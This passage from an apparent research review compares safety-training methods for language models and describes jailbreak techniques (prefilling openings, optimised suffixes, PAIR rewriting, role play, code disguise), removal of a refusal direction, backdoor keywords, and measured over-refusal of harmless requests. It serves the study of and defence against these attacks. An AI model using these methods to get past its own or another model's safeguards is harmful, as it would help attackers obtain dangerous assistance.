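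They then compared three kinds of safety data on Llama 2 7B Chat, the third of which included insertions. For each request, they tried 32 random positions in the refusal, picked the one from which the current model was most likely to continue harmfully, and trained the model to refuse from there.

| What comes before the refusal in training | Prefilling, 25 tokens | Prefilling, 100 tokens | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens |
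|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request only | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| The request and a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| The request and a partial refusal with a harmful insertion | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on harmful openings alone prevented about three quarters of the short insertion attacks, although the model had never seen one. Lyu and colleagues say that this training transfers poorly to insertions, but their figures can be read more favorably. The model had evidently learned something about abandoning a harmful answer that did not depend on where the harm began.

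Training on insertions worked about as well against prefilling as training on openings did on Llama 2, but on Gemma 2 9B it let through 13.8% of 25-token prefilling attacks, compared with 7.1% for training on openings. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of the insertions from the benefit of searching for the worst position. The search adapts the training to the current model, so it changes more than the list of examples.

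### Whether later positions receive too little training

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a third account in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that gradients weaken with distance from the start of an answer, so training ends before it has finished changing the later positions. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive gradient from many terms in the loss, while later tokens depend on a longer context that dilutes the signal.

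They found the same pattern as Qi and colleagues in a newer model. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between Llama 3.1 8B and its base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on. This shows that the model changed most at the start, but not that distance from the start was why it changed less later. Distance alone cannot prevent learning, because pretraining uses the same log loss on far longer texts and base models still learn to predict words late in a document very well.

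Bach and colleagues look for positions that need more training by finding tokens that the base model considers more probable than the trained model does. They call these tokens base-favoured and treat them as signs of incomplete learning. In their tests, the tokens were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. It is doubtful that they show incomplete learning, because a token becomes base-favoured when training lowers its probability, and because these tokens were more common at the start of an answer, where training had changed the model most.

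Their experiment with these tokens is more persuasive than the label. As Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote, they compared its score for each token with the base model's and lowered the scores of tokens the base model favoured, which exaggerates whatever difference training has made. The success rate of a four-token prefilling attack fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and results on most ability tests changed by less than a point.

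So the trained model still leaned towards safety after a harmful opening, but too weakly to refuse reliably. This is hard to reconcile with Young's prediction that later changes have nothing to do with harm. But the opening was only four tokens long, and the harm horizon could lie beyond it. The intervention also raised the KL divergence to between 6 and 10, a very large change, and some answers may have counted as safe because they were incoherent.

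Bach and colleagues then built the correction into training. The model learns from a teacher whose scores are 1.2 times those of the trained model minus 0.2 times those of the base model, which exaggerates the effect of earlier training by a fifth. An extra penalty lowers the scores of tokens in harmful answers that the base model favours. Across Llama and Qwen models, the method cut attack success rates by 48% to 98%. It changes the loss, but applies it to harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which ordinary safety data leave out.

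### Where the three accounts disagree

All three accounts predict that safety training changes the later part of an answer only slightly. Young argues that this is because the opening has already settled the outcome, Lyu and colleagues because the base model can already predict the later words, and Bach and colleagues because those words are far from the start. These causes usually occur together, because a typical refusal settles the outcome in its first few words and then continues predictably.

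Researchers could test these explanations on less typical answers. Suppose a model writes a story that stays harmless for 200 tokens and then either includes dangerous instructions or leaves them out. RLHF should change the model most at that late choice if Young is right, but only weakly if distance matters instead. A second experiment could use refusals whose later sentences vary so much that the base model cannot predict them. If Lyu and colleagues are right, SFT on these refusals would change later positions more than SFT on stock refusals does.

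The papers disagree less about remedies than about mechanisms. Young's penalty needs harmful openings, Lyu and colleagues insert harmful passages into refusals, and Bach and colleagues train on harmful answers. All three remedies give the model harmful text that its original safety training lacked. A model may need these examples because its pretrained network continues a harmful answer unless training teaches it to stop.

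### A supplied opening in late 2026

Developers have known about shallow alignment for more than two years, but it can still leave a leading open-weight model almost unprotected. The Chinese developer Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as its most capable open-weight model, in the 3-trillion-parameter class (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Two weeks later, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested it for FAR.AI (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026). When they asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. When they began its answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

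The earlier result on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where prefilling worked on 99.6% of requests, was therefore not unique to one company. Both figures are far above the 57.0% that Qi and colleagues measured on Llama 2 7B Chat, but the difference may come partly from the openings used. Qi and colleagues used the first words of ready-made harmful answers, whereas a tester looking for weaknesses can choose an opening because it works well. Newer models may also be better at turning a short opening into a useful answer. The higher figures therefore do not show that newer models are more shallowly aligned.

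The Kimi test shows how much the model's safety depends on who writes the opening of an answer. It does not measure the KL divergence at each position or show whether Moonshot trained the model on recovery examples. Either Moonshot used such examples and they did not cover this opening, or it left out a defence that has been public since 2024.

### Whether reasoning spreads the change

Reasoning models could be more deeply aligned, because they have many more tokens in which to recognise a harmful request and change course. But reasoning could also just move the decisive words from the start of the answer into the reasoning before it.

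In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its decision matched the known nature of the conversation. When they compared predictions token by token, they found that training had concentrated its effect on the brief deliberation before the reply, rather than on the reply's first words.

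They had hoped for this result, because if a few words control the rest of the output, a developer can use those words for a considered decision instead of a stock refusal. The table gives the results for the version that rewards only the decision. Safety scores are averaged over five sets of attacks that span several turns of conversation.

| Model | Safe replies, original | Safe replies, new format without training | Safe replies, after training | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
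|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% | 10.0%, 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% | 7.2%, 26.4% |

The new format helped by itself, particularly on Qwen, but training on the decision added more. Part of that gain may have come from the models refusing more often in general, since both also refused more harmless requests. The trained models refused more than half of a second, harder set of harmless requests.

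Safety still depends on a few words. Even before training, forcing the model to write a decision to refuse produced a safe reply in every case. An attacker who can write the start of the output could presumably force a decision to comply in the same way. The method protects against a user who can only send messages, but it may offer much less protection on an open-weight model.

A reward that covers the whole chain of reasoning might spread the change beyond the first words. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model separate rewards for assessing safety in its reasoning, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two consistent, and giving useful advice when it refuses. In Young's terms, this score depends on much more than the opening, so later positions should receive more gradient. Sun and colleagues report better safety on models with 1.5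 billion to 671 billion parameters, and fewer needless refusals than rival methods.

Safety scores could improve under either outcome, however, because a single sentence of reasoning could still determine everything after it. Ma and colleagues' measurement is more direct, but it comes from 8-billion-parameter models with a short, fixed format. Long, free-form reasoning gives a model more chances to change course. Researchers would have to compare the model's predictions at each position before and after safety training to find out whether it learns to use those chances.

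## Whether training on attacks protects against new ones

Recovery examples and patches protect a model against known attacks. As a model learns, adversarial training automatically searches for inputs that make the model comply and then trains it on them.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) set out the usual form for language models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. For a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$, the inner search finds

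$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\ \log\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

and the outer step changes the model to minimise

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)+\log\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)$$

$T(x)$ is the set of changes the search may make, such as adding 20 tokens to the end of the request. The outer step makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely on the changed request. The method comes from image classifiers, where the search maximises a loss and the outer step minimises the same loss. Here the two losses only partly match, because the search's loss leaves out the refusal.

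Adversarial training changes the objective and the data together. The search writes new training inputs, but the maximum also changes what the loss measures. If the search can only make small changes, of length at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\log\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\approx\log\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x)+\epsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x\log\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x)\big\|$$

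Training therefore lowers both the probability of the harmful answer and how fast that probability can rise when the request changes. Suppose the harmful answer has a log-probability of −20, or about two in a billion, and the gradient has length 150. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the harmful answer's log-probability rises to about −5, or 0.7%, on the worst nearby input. Ordinary safety training does not take this worst-case probability into account.

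If adversarial training protects only against attacks in $T(x)$, it is mainly an efficient way to collect data. If it also protects against attacks outside $T(x)$, which the search could never have produced, the objective is partly responsible for the protection.

### Searched suffixes

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced R2D2, the first method to work well on a chat model, in *HarmBench*, along with the benchmark of that name. They generated attacks with GCG, the standard search for optimised suffixes. It needs about 20 minutes to produce one suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters, so they kept a pool of 180 prompts with attack suffixes and improved a few of the suffixes before each training step. Every 50 steps they replaced a fifth of the pool.

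They trained the base model Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench's 200 self-contained requests.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG suffixes, used in training | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| AutoPrompt, an older token search | 79.5% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 83.4% | 5.2% |
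| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP, a branching version of PAIR | 83.0% | 76.5% |

Zephyr rarely refuses anything, so much of the improvement may come from ordinary refusal training. The differences within the last column are more informative. R2D2 resisted other token searches completely and role-play prompts fairly well, but rewriting the request in fluent English worked almost as often as on Zephyr.

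Results on another 100 HarmBench requests, each of which comes with a passage of background text, suggest why. The R2D2 model complied with 48% of these requests when testers sent them unaltered, but with none when testers added suffixes optimised on other models. The same suffixes worked 82.3% of the time on Zephyr. R2D2 had apparently learned to refuse any request that ends in gibberish, even if it would otherwise have complied. The WildJailbreak model trained only on harmful prompts made a similar mistake.

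R2D2 also learned to refuse many harmless requests that were phrased like harmful ones. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests as blunt commands, the style of HarmBench's harmful requests. R2D2 answered 42.5% of them, while Zephyr answered all 40. For example, R2D2 refused to tell a story when ordered to but agreed when asked politely.

Protection seems to extend to longer attacks of the same type. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues that a model can resist suffixes of length proportional to $M$ after training on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt M$. If both constants of proportionality were 1, training on 20-token suffixes would protect against 400-token ones. The proof concerns a simplified setting in which the attacker alters examples in the prompt, but the paper also reports experiments with GCG on five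 real models. Training on short suffixes is useful because finding long ones takes a lot of compute. The result concerns only suffixes, so it gives no reason to expect protection against PAIR.

### Perturbed embeddings

A model first converts each token into a vector, called an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues let the search alter these vectors directly instead of choosing new words. Vectors can change by any small amount, so ten gradient steps are enough. They estimate that R2D2 needed 299 times as much computation as the more demanding of their two methods. The true ratio may be smaller, because they assume 2,000 training steps for R2D2, while Mazeika and colleagues report 500.

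Their first method, CAT, uses the loss above and adds ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The second, CAPO, uses identity preference optimisation, the variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between two answers. The reference model scores the answers given the plain request, while the trained model scores them given the altered one. At $\beta = 0.25$ the target gap is 2, so the trained model's odds of refusal under attack should be about 7.4 times the reference model's odds without one.

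The search alters each embedding by 5% to 30% of a typical embedding's length, which is probably too little to turn most words into other words. It adds no tokens and never produces readable text, so all the attacks in the table are outside the training set. The team used 40 harmful requests, so each success adds 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless commands answered |
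|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| with CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| with CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |

Training on altered embeddings clearly helped against text attacks, but the gains against PAIR were uneven. CAT left PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-Mini unchanged, while CAPO reduced it to zero with the same harmful requests. The objective may explain this difference, but the size of the perturbation, the number of passes over the data and the use of ordinary conversations also differed. On Gemma, the results of CAPO and CAT against PAIR differed by only one request, and CAT did better against GCG.

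Embedding training also cut PAIR's success rate on Zephyr from 87.5% to 10%, far more than on Mistral 7B Instruct. Both models are fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, so pretraining can't easily explain the difference. It might come from the slightly larger perturbations used on Zephyr or from the models' different instruction tuning.

In a control experiment, CAPO's preference loss gave almost no protection against GCG without the search for difficult inputs. Training Gemma with the loss on unaltered requests lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points when the search was included. On Phi-3-Mini, GCG's success rate was 2.5 points higher after training without the search than with no training at all.

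The details of the loss still mattered. Mazeika and colleagues had penalised the harmful answer using $\log(1-p)$ instead of $\log p$, where $p$ is the answer's probability. When Xhonneux and colleagues tried the $\log(1-p)$ penalty in their own method, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

It is not obvious why training on small changes to embedding vectors should protect a model against attacks with new wording. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses this question in a simplified attention model with an embedding layer. Other researchers train on both kinds of attack as a hedge. For example, MixAT, as described in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), adds some text attacks to the embedding search at a similar running time.

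### Perturbed activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) moved the search deeper into the network, to the activations (the vectors that pass between layers) at four depths. They altered activations only at the positions that hold the request, searching for changes that make a harmful answer likely. They reasoned that later layers represent more abstract ideas, so a small change there might correspond to many different prompts.

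They trained two versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same harmful requests, each request paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For one version only, the search altered both embeddings and activations during training. Neither version was trained on any of the attacks below.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
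| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Many-shot prompts with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

This is one of the better comparisons of objectives because both versions used the same prompts and answers. The examples alone account for about 84% of the improvement against prefilling and GCG. Against PAIR, training on the examples alone made the model slightly more vulnerable, and only the version with perturbations improved on the original model. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that changes to the loss contributed more against attacks that looked less like the training data.

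The model trained with perturbations still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Its training also took nine times as much computation as plain refusal training.

The same paper has a more direct test of whether an objective can make up for missing data. It uses five models in which other researchers had planted a backdoor, a secret keyword that makes the model behave harmfully. A developer who doesn't know the keyword can't put it in the training set, so a backdoor is a deliberate gap in coverage. Ordinary DPO on harmless answers did little to remove the backdoors. On one model, the average safety reward for prompts with the keyword was −12.9 initially, −8.7 after DPO, and 2.7 after DPO with perturbed activations.

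The team also added other researchers' guesses at the keyword to DPO's training prompts, but DPO reached only −4.2 on that model. Changing the objective worked far better here than adding examples, though the guesses were only approximate and a backdoor planted by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than a weakness from pretraining.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) dropped the search altogether. Their idea was that attacks vary endlessly, but all of them have to bring the model into an internal state from which it writes something harmful. They trained the model to scramble that state, using the loss

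$$c_s\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x_s),h_0(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\big\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\big\|$$

where $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ are the activations of the trained and original models, $x_s$ is harmful text and $x_r$ is ordinary text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their old direction, and the second keeps everything else in place. During training, the weight $c_s$ shrinks and $c_r$ grows. A model trained this way often begins a harmful answer and then breaks down into nonsense instead of refusing.

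Zou and colleagues compared the method with R2D2 on models derived from Mistral 7B. They trained the circuit breakers on none of these attacks.

| Attack | Mistral 7B Instruct | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP prompts from another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
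| Translation into six languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |

R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it had trained on, and against translation, but much worse against rewriting and prefilling. The circuit-breaker model also refused fewer harmless requests. Of 500 taken from real conversations, it refused 3.4%, compared with 10.6% for R2D2 and 2.0% for the original model. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, circuit breakers lowered the average success rate over ten attacks from 38.1% to 3.8%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

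Experiments with parts of the method make it less clear that the objective explains this result, because no loss was best on both models tested. Zou and colleagues kept the data fixed and tried other losses. On Llama 3, pushing the activations towards random directions gave an average attack success rate of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss, and two further losses failed to train. On Mistral, random directions gave 6.1% and the cosine loss 7.0%. One of the losses that had failed on Llama 3 gave 2.8% on Mistral, but it somewhat reduced the model's general ability.

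They also used the same data to train a small classifier that reads the model's activations and stops the answer when it detects harm. Averaged over five settings on Mistral, attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time against the original model, 14.3% with the classifier and 11.2% with circuit breakers. Without changing the model, the classifier achieved about 96% of the reduction that circuit breakers did on Mistral, and about 87% on Llama 3. The attackers didn't try to evade the classifier, so these figures overstate its protection, but they suggest that the particular loss mattered less than having examples of harmful answers and acting on the model's internal state.

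The data still had to cover the right harms. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest within that category, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime protected other categories less than training on a broad one. Circuit breakers reduce the need to list every kind of attack, but a developer still has to list the kinds of harmful answer, which is probably a much shorter list.

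### The prompts that the search starts from

Searching near the training prompts can't find a prompt that is far from all of them. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) base their argument on this limit in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They attribute the error of adversarial training partly to failing to find the worst change to a given prompt, and partly to having too few prompts to start with. They argue that researchers have worked hard on the search but neglected the prompts, and that this is why translating a request or putting it in the past tense can still defeat models that resist elaborate suffixes.

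To remedy this, they started with a harmful answer and used a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order, to generate prompts that might have led to it. For each of 100 harmful requests, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect. They then ran CAT on these 1,600 prompts.

They compared the result with CAT trained on the original data, using the same loss, optimiser settings and number of updates, and reported considerably better robustness with the generated prompts. This is good evidence that the training data limit robustness even in a method built around its objective. The evaluation included GCG, PAIR and random resampling, none of which the model had trained on. It also included prompts from a diffusion model, which are a weaker test of generalisation because the training prompts came from the same kind of source.

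Their theorem gives a condition under which generated prompts are good enough:

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

$R$ is the average worst-case loss on real or generated prompts, $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the distributions of real and generated prompts differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $M$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the two average losses differ by at most 1. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$, because nobody knows the distribution of real prompts. The bound also applies to an average, which a rare attack hardly affects.

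Hu and colleagues also found that generated prompts which worked on Llama 3 8B carried over to five other models more often than GCG suffixes or randomly altered prompts did. The five included two that had been through latent adversarial training or circuit-breaker training. Hu and colleagues distinguish weaknesses that many models share, because they learned from similar text, from weaknesses specific to one model. This fits the results of Chang and colleagues, whose models had many jailbreaks in common but differed in the details. More varied prompts should help with the shared weaknesses, but finding the model-specific ones requires searching each model.

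### When the attacker adapts

All of these success rates depend on how hard the attacker tried. Zou and colleagues reported that attacks on the embeddings worked 15.7% of the time on Mistral with circuit breakers and 9.6% on Llama 3. Within weeks, Schwinn (2024) reached 100% with a few simple changes to the attack (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*). An attacker needs the model's weights to alter embeddings, so this doesn't mean a chat user could do the same. Since then, attackers have broken many published defences that had reported success rates near zero, by tailoring their methods to each one.

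A low score can also come from a search that got stuck. Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG could not make the target answer likely on the R2D2 model however long it ran. TAP still drew harmful answers from R2D2, so successful attacks existed that GCG could not find. Xhonneux and colleagues checked for this problem by removing the limit on perturbation size. The attack then succeeded on all their models, which makes it less likely that their training had merely caused the search to get stuck.

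Lyu and colleagues report that training on the worst insertion point also protected Llama 2 7B Chat against attacks on the prompt, which are a different type. GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, and PAIR's from 7.5% to 1.0%. However, the "before" figures for all four attacks are identical to those in *HarmBench*, so they probably come from that paper and not from a new run. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same refusals without insertions.

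These problems weaken the evidence for the objective explanation more than the evidence for the data explanation. If training improves resistance only to attacks similar to the trained one, that suggests the model learned from the new examples, which favours the data explanation. The best evidence for this pattern is that rewritten requests still worked on R2D2, and later attacks cannot change that result. The objective explanation is favoured when changing the loss improves resistance to many types of attack. The evidence for this is that the attacks tried so far failed, and a better attacker could overturn it.

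The second pattern deserves to be taken seriously because Sheshadri and colleagues used the same examples and tests for both of their models. The difference would be an illusion only if stronger attacks succeeded much more often than the tested ones on the model with perturbations, but not on the other. That is possible, since Han and colleagues' adaptive attacker found a gap between two methods that had barely appeared under fixed attacks. Researchers tested all four main methods on models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the gains in leading models is unknown.

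Sheshadri and colleagues manually found a jailbreak for their best Llama 3 model. It presented a harmful request as a question about history, much like the past-tense attack that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had blocked on another model by training it on a few hundred examples.

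## What happens inside a model when refusal fails

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm, and that detection has to trigger a refusal. An attack success rate measures how often refusal fails, but not which step failed. Researchers can look for both steps in the model's activations. If the model detects the harm in a jailbroken request and still complies, detection has generalised to the jailbreak but has failed to trigger refusal, which suggests that the training objective is responsible. If the model doesn't detect the harm, a gap in the training data is the more likely cause.

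Behaviour alone can't distinguish the two cases. Assume for simplicity that a model never refuses a request unless it recognises harm:

$$\Pr(\text{refuse}) = \Pr(\text{recognise})\;\Pr(\text{refuse}\mid\text{recognise})$$

If the model recognises 99% of plain harmful requests and refuses 98% of the ones it recognises, it refuses 97% overall. One attack might cut the recognition rate to 30%, while another leaves recognition unchanged but cuts the refusal rate for recognised requests to 30%. Either way, the model refuses roughly 30% of harmful requests.

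The main weakness of this test is that the training data for the link between detecting harm and refusing can also have gaps. A model may have learned in pretraining that bomb recipes are dangerous in any setting. If its safety training paired only plain requests with refusals, it may detect the harm in a role-play request and still comply, because it was never trained to refuse in role play.

A missing signal is also ambiguous, because the model may be unable to understand the input rather than have a coverage gap. The measurement can mislead too. According to the forum post *Harmfulness directions in olmo*, a direction that seems to track harm can depend on superficial wording, and different kinds of harm do not share one direction. The model also may not use a signal that researchers can read, so they have to change the signal and check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

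### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave researchers the basic tool. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just after each instruction, where the chat format adds a few tokens of its own. They then subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}h(x)$$

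$H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $S$ is the set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the activation vector at a given layer and token. Each layer and token position gives one candidate, and the team kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

Adding the direction replaces $h$ with $h + r$. Removing it subtracts only the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

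where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. For example, if the harmful average is $(4, 3)$ and the harmless average is $(1, -1)$, then $r = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. An activation of $(5, 5)$ has a component of 7 along $\hat r$, and removing it leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has none.

Removing the direction largely stopped 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed general ability. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU without it and 79.9% with it.

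Removing the direction did not always disable the model's other defences. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its default system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation), but only 22.6% with it.

All 13 models had such a direction, whether their developers had used preference optimisation or fine-tuning alone. Evidently neither objective prevents refusal from depending on something this simple, although the models' data and pretraining also differed.

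Arditi and colleagues also found that adding an optimised suffix to harmful requests reduced Qwen 1.8B's activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. Attention heads move information between tokens, and the heads that contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The team tested only one suffix on one small model.

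That experiment cannot show whether recognition or refusal failed. Harmful and harmless instructions differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them, so the difference between their averages mixes the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### More than one direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later used gradients instead of averages to search for directions that control refusal, and found several that do so independently rather than just one. Ifebi and colleagues summarise the result by saying that refusal occupies cones, each containing infinitely many directions that can control it.

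*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each category had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. A single direction therefore works well for controlling refusal, even though it is a poor description of everything the model has learned about refusing.

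Refusal also seems to use similar mechanisms across languages. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction computed in one safety-trained language also works in others. When a model complies with a translated request, it is probably because the request fails to activate these mechanisms, not because the model lacks them in that language.

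### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful instructions that models accepted and harmless ones that models refused. To separate harm from refusal, they checked which other instructions these resembled in the models' internal representations.

At the last token of the user's instruction, the models' internal representations of harmful instructions they accepted resembled those of other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the chat format's own tokens, they resembled those of other accepted instructions. The models therefore seem to detect harm first and determine whether to refuse a few tokens later. In Llama 2, the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees.

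The team then asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Steering a harmless request along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". They concluded that steering along the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm.

The test gives good evidence that the harm direction represents something besides refusal, but not that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement intact. A commenter on the team's forum post pointed out that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mainly produces words of refusal, and that "No" counts as one here. But if the direction pushes the model to say "No", it would do so whether or not the judgement had changed. In the team's example, steering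 along it produced "No" even for a request to make a bomb.

Jailbreak prompts produced a low refusal signal overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some types of jailbreak. On Qwen2, a detector based on the harm signal caught 75% of jailbreaks that worked by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. In about three quarters of those cases, the harm signal was present but the model still complied. By the recognition test, this points to a failure in the link between the harm signal and refusal.

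Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, argue that this separation between recognizing harm and refusing is general. They measured harm recognition after switching off the attention heads most responsible for refusal, so that refusal would not affect the measurement. The directions for recognition and refusal were nearly opposite in early layers and almost unrelated in deep ones. They think jailbreaks exploit this separation.

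Their steering results are less uniform. They steered three models towards recognising harm in 100 ambiguous prompts. Llama 3.1 8B interpreted 42 as harmful but refused only about 4 of those, usually writing harmful content with a warning attached. Mistral 7B interpreted 74 as harmful and refused about 69 of them, and Qwen2.5 7B refused about 90 of the 96 it interpreted as harmful. So in two of the three models, recognising harm usually led to refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that directions at right angles can still affect each other when researchers intervene on them, so a low cosine similarity between two directions does not prove that they are unconnected.

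### What different attacks suppress

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three types of successful jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They measured both signals in a late layer, at the end of the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the answer.

| Type of attack | Harm signal, prompt | Refusal signal, prompt | Both signals, answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona role play | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
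| Rewriting in fluent language (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The first and third rows match the two failure modes that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. With role play, the model still recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, as expected from competing objectives. Code hides the harm from the model, as expected from mismatched generalisation. PAIR fits neither the theory nor the paper's own summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present.

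The last column complicates the test further, because even when the prompt didn't register as harmful, the answer did once the model had begun writing it. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model knows what it is producing. But they computed the harm signal for answers by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so a jailbroken answer may score high only because it resembles other harmful text. Still, the signal is available and does not stop the model from answering, as we would expect from shallow alignment.

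Their remedy adds a penalty for each harmful prompt:

$$\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities of the model's activations with the two directions, and $m$ is the target level for both in training. With $m = 0.5$, a role-play prompt with a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.4, all from the weak refusal signal. A coded prompt with both signals at 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.8. A similar penalty applies to the answer.

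The method cut average attack success by a factor of about 4.7 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.8 on Qwen2.5 7B. Like circuit breakers, it acts on the model's internal states and not just the words of its answer. But the penalty raises each signal separately, so it does not directly teach the model to refuse whatever it recognises. It also applies only to harmful prompts in the training set. Training includes ordinary log loss on written refusals as well, so the gain does not come only from the new penalty.

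### When successful jailbreaks look less harmful

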